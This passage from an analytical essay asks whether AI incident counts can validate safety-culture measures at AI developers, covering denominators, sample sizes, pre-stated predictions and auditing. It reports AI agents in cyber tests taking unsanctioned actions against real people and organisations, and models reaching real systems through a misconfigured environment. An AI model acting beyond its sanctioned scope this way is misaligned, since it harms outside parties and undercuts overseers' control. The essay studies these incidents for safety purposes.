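People may also miss events because nothing seems unusual. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many important AI failures look so much like normal operation that organisations get used to them before recognising them as hazards. They offer this as a perspective and don't estimate how common such failures are. But OpenAI's experience in June fits the argument, because its staff saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

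### Counts with and without a denominator

Microsoft's AI incidents increased nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the millions of users GPT-4 attracted. If use grew more than tenfold, the rate of incidents relative to use fell, but nobody outside Microsoft can check this because company policy required the researchers to hide the actual numbers.

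A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a better-defined rate. AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions and declared one security incident.

The tests took place from 25 to 28 July 2026. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which states that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real harm. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that the challenges used simulated corporate networks and that the providers' filters against dangerous requests were deliberately off. The agents also had internet access, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

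Models acted without permission in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a rough 95% interval from 4.5% to 14%. AISI tested seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. If AISI had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have acted without permission in about half of its runs. A different mix of models would have produced a different overall rate.

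Anthropic's search found that a model gained access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was almost 2,000 times as high. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's tests were 2,000 times as safe, because AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model gained access. By Anthropic's standard, the British test would probably have had no incidents.

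The models also had different amounts of opportunity in the two kinds of run. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's tests were supposed to have none. All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in or through one partner's test environment, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had offered such access, the rate among them would have been six in 1,000, or 0.6%.

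Neither rate applies to public use of these models. Anthropic's tests, like AISI's, ran without the company's usual filters against misuse, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

Even the number of runs is a crude measure of exposure, because one agent may finish in minutes while another works for days and has far more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. Hours of operation would be a better denominator, but METR could describe OpenAI's transcripts only as "extremely long" because OpenAI had redacted some of the figures to protect its intellectual property.

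## Using incident counts to test safety culture measures at AI developers

A simple way to test a measure of safety culture would be to score each AI developer on it, count the developer's incidents over the following year, and pass the measure if the scores and counts are correlated. Regulators may soon have the information to try this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to track and report incidents and to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by reminding employees of the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions.

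### Why the simple test fails

Nobody has said which result would count against a safety culture measure, so comparing its scores with incident counts provides no evidence that it works. If developers with high scores have fewer incidents, supporters of the measure can credit prevention, as Vogus and Sutcliffe did for hospital units. If those developers have more incidents, supporters can credit openness about reporting them, as Edmondson did. Supporters could even explain a correlation of zero, because the two effects might cancel out.

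A survey that asks about speaking up is even more likely to correlate with report rates, because staff who say they can admit mistakes without punishment will probably report more of them. The correlation can appear even if the survey results are unrelated to how often things go wrong. In Tang and colleagues' survey of nurses, psychological safety, the feeling that one can admit mistakes without punishment, was linked to reporting separately from safety climate. That link doesn't show whether those nurses had fewer needle injuries.

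*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, says that psychological safety affects whether people raise the hazards they have identified, while the diversity of the staff affects which hazards anyone sees. According to the paper, research in this area measures productivity and profit more often than safety.

Studies in other industries also suggest that culture surveys agree best with what staff say about themselves. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises meta-analyses in which culture scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' reports of how safely they behaved, but only −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries. Part of the difference may arise because the same people answered the questions about culture and about behaviour, and someone who likes their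 employer may answer both favourably.

### What the ratings of twelve developers measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public ratings of developers' risk culture. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, in which each company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria, including three on culture.

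| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
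| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

These are scores for written commitments. Anthropic earned its 90% for speak-up culture by promising to let staff report breaches of its framework anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. G42, an Emirati company, also scored 90%, for promising reporting channels and anonymity. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. xAI's 50% for risk culture was based partly on a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

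A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, so Google DeepMind's 0% for speak-up culture isn't evidence that its staff are afraid to speak up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good practices and a thin document may score lower than one with poor practices and a detailed document. They also report that xAI, which had the second-highest average for culture, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

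Ratings also depend on which documents the raters read. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) drew on codes of conduct, published policies and companies' questionnaire answers. It credited OpenAI with publishing its full policy on raising concerns, but Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising to protect people who use it. Neither rating involved watching what happens when an employee reports a problem.

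Suppose someone compares the speak-up scores with the intrusions of 2026. In July, Anthropic, which had the higher score, announced three incidents, and OpenAI announced one. This would validate the scores if more incidents indicate openness, but refute them if more incidents indicate danger. Counting the agents involved instead of incidents would reverse both conclusions.

The comparison would be worthless even if everyone agreed on how to count incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement, not through an employee's report to an anonymous channel. The scores also describe the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, before any of the announced intrusions.

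### Too few developers to compare

Even with better culture scores, the sample of developers would be too small. With eight developers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with all 12 companies in the table, about 0.58. Correlations between culture and safety records are usually much weaker. In the English hospital data, the correlation between report rates and whether staff felt encouraged to report was 0.26.

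If the true correlation were also 0.26 among AI developers, a study of eight of them would have only about a 9% chance of finding a significant result. Any significant correlation it found would be at least 2.7 times the true value or have the wrong sign. A study would need about 114 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that size, which is more than the number of leading AI developers.

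Small samples have also limited these tests in other industries. Morrow and colleagues cite a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that found correlations in the expected direction, but none were significant. With 13 installations, a correlation had to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

Morrow and colleagues' study is the closest precedent for a proper test. They had 2,876 survey responses from 63 American nuclear sites, covering 97% of the country's plants. They named 11 measures of performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and human error rates, and predicted that all of them would be lower where the culture score was higher, both at the time and a year later. They expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30. Survey scores were significantly related to several of the measures.

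Stating the direction and size in advance makes this result more convincing than one explained afterwards. However, 63 sites give only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about a 67% chance of detecting one of 0.30. With 22 predictions, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average.

One prediction was that staff at plants with a good culture would make fewer allegations to the regulator, on the reasoning that people go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in their own company's procedures. Few allegations could plausibly reflect a good culture, but they could also mean that staff are too frightened to complain to either the company or the regulator. Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure because they happen whether or not anyone complains.

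A developer can get a larger sample by comparing its teams. With 40 teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant, a much lower threshold than with eight developers. A study of 40 teams would still have only about a 37% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. Surveying the same teams again a year later would help less than adding 40 new ones, because a team that is unusual one year will probably be unusual the next.

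### Two predictions that could turn out wrong

A better test uses the two factors that a report rate combines. Before anyone looks at the incident data, the people who designed the culture measure should commit themselves to two predictions:

1. Teams with higher scores report a larger fraction of their real events.
2. Teams with higher scores have fewer independently detected events per unit of exposure, such as an hour of agent operation.

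Auditors can test both predictions by reviewing each team's logs, provided they don't see the team's culture score. They can test the first by calculating what share of the events they find had already been reported by the team, and the second by counting the events they find per hour. For events that leave no trace in the logs, the developer could plant test events or compare two incomplete lists of events.

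The second prediction matters more, because the first is likely to be right for any survey that asks about speaking up, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest. The link they found between safety climate and reporting was much the same when they adjusted for how many injuries and splashes each nurse had had. A stricter test would leave out the questions about speaking up and check whether the rest of the survey still predicts which teams have fewer events.

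The developer also has to run the survey before the period in which it counts events, because a team that has just had a serious incident may rate its culture lower as a result. And it has to estimate the reporting fraction in the same way for every team. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, found that estimates of underreporting vary with how researchers measure it, so using different methods for two teams could create a difference between their estimates.

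### An example with 40 teams

Suppose a developer surveys 40 teams that run agents and divides them into the 20 with the highest culture scores and the 20 with the lowest. Over the next six months, auditors search the logs of 10,000 hours of agent operation from each half. Assume for now that they find every event. The table gives three possible results, all invented.

| | Events per 1,000 hours | Share reported | Reports per 1,000 hours |
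|---|---|---|---|
| Result A, high-scoring teams | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Result A, low-scoring teams | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Result B, high-scoring teams | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Result B, low-scoring teams | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Result C, high-scoring teams | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Result C, low-scoring teams | 10 | 60% | 6 |

In result A, both predictions are right. The high-scoring teams have half as many events and report twice as large a share of them. In result C, both predictions are wrong, and anyone who used the survey to find safe teams would pick the dangerous ones. The report rates in A and C are identical, so someone with only the incident counts couldn't tell which of the two results they had.

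In Result B, the high-scoring teams file twice as many reports as the others but have just as many events. The survey measures reporting culture, and the developer shouldn't use it as evidence that a team's agents are less dangerous. This result is the most likely to mislead because supporters of the measure might take the extra reports as proof that it works.

The developer also has to decide in advance how large a difference it is looking for. In result B, the auditors found 200 events in each half. If the events were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 18% fewer events in the high-scoring teams to 22% more. This result counts against the measure if its designers had predicted at least 25% fewer events, but the test was too small to confirm or rule out a prediction of 10% fewer.

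The interval would be wider for real events, because they cluster, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents did. Analysts should count linked events once and use the team, not the event, as the unit of analysis.

Auditors won't find every event either. This does little harm if they find the same share in every team, say 80%, because the ratio between the two halves stays the same. But high-scoring teams could easily keep better logs, and auditors would then find a larger share of their events, making those teams look more dangerous than they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that documentation works as a safety practice only when it is part of how a team solves problems, rather than something people fill in afterwards because it is required. The auditors should therefore use logs that the developer records centrally and in the same way for all teams.

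### When people begin to use the score

If a culture score passed this test, regulators might inspect low-scoring developers more often, investors might ask for the score before investing, and executives might reward the managers of high-scoring teams. These uses would give the people being measured a reason to raise the score without improving the culture. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a survey can hint to staff that they should answer favorably.

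Incentives can push ratings of written commitments up or down. Stelling and colleagues point out that public ratings may lead companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. But California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Either reaction would change a company's rating without changing anything for an engineer who has noticed a problem.

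A developer should therefore repeat the test after it starts using the score, because a survey that once predicted incidents may stop doing so when promotions depend on the answers.

To protect the incident data as well, the people who classify events shouldn't work for anyone whose record depends on the result, as the quality assurance manager at Dallas-Fort Worth did. Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's incidents suggests that separate classifiers can be consistent. Two researchers independently sorted serious incidents by symptom, cause and remedy, and their agreement was close to perfect (0.89 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Those scores come from the best of several rounds, so the first attempts were probably less consistent. The classifiers should also keep each event's original category on file, so that auditors can see how often events are downgraded.

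Nobody should have a target for the number of incidents, whether low or high. A low target gives people a reason to hide events, as at Network Rail's contractors, and a high one gives them a reason to report trivia. Managers could instead be responsible for what happens after a report. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend easy reporting channels, protection for people who escalate a concern, and fixed routines for turning reports into changes to tests, interfaces and policies. If managers were judged on the percentage of reports they resolved, however, they would prefer reports of problems that are easy to fix.

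Outside auditors are needed because a developer controls its own logs and decides who sees them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether it has safety policies. It warns that few organisations are qualified to do this, but expects demand to produce more, as happened with product testing laboratories.

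Most developers have promised little of this kind. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit, and all 12 scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could find it compliant without checking whether the safeguards worked.

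### Does automated monitoring make reporting irrelevant?

AI developers' systems record what agents do, so the counts of some events don't depend on people's willingness to report them. Where monitors reliably catch a type of event, the count follows the hazard rate, as it did for aircraft near Reagan airport. This makes the second prediction easier to test at an AI developer than in a hospital. But the reporting fraction for those events will be close to one in every team, so the first prediction has to be tested on events that the monitors miss.

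Many AI incidents come to light only when people report them, as more than a third did in Microsoft's AI services. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly over many users, a developer may be unable to detect it and have to rely on complaints from the people affected.

Monitors also depend on human decisions. Chen and colleagues describe one that raised a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the past hour. A manager who wanted fewer recorded incidents could ask for a threshold of 6%. When monitors raise many alerts, people have to sort real events from false alarms, and a team that is tired of alerts or afraid of a bad record may dismiss too many of them.

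### Can teams with different work be compared?

A harder objection to answer is that teams' work differs too much for comparisons between them to be useful. A team that tests agents on hacking will have dangerous events more often than one that builds a customer service assistant, however good its culture is. If hacking teams also happen to give more cynical survey answers, the culture score will seem to predict events when it only reflects the type of work.

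The developer can reduce this problem by comparing teams only with others that do similar work. If the 40 teams fall into four types, this raises the correlation needed for significance only from about 0.31 to 0.32. The larger difficulty is finding teams that are really alike, since two groups that both test hacking may use different models and give them different access to the internet.

Another option is to compare each team with its own past. A guide from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, describes a precedent in which researchers set out to validate a safety culture survey at one contractor using changes in performance data the company had collected itself. This approach removes lasting differences between teams in the type of work they do, but other things may change at the same time as culture. If a team's culture score rises in the month it gets a more capable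 model, a change in its incident count could come from either. Comparing it with teams that received the same model while their scores stayed level helps separate the two effects.

Neither method makes comparisons between developers reliable. Staff at one company may give an 8 out of 10 for conditions that staff at another would give a 6, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the industry has no standard way of classifying incidents. A score that works for comparing teams within one developer might therefore fail to identify the safer of two developers. A regulator could ask several developers to run the same test with the same definitions and check whether the score works within each one. If it did, that would be a good reason to use the score to find teams that need attention, but not to rank the developers.
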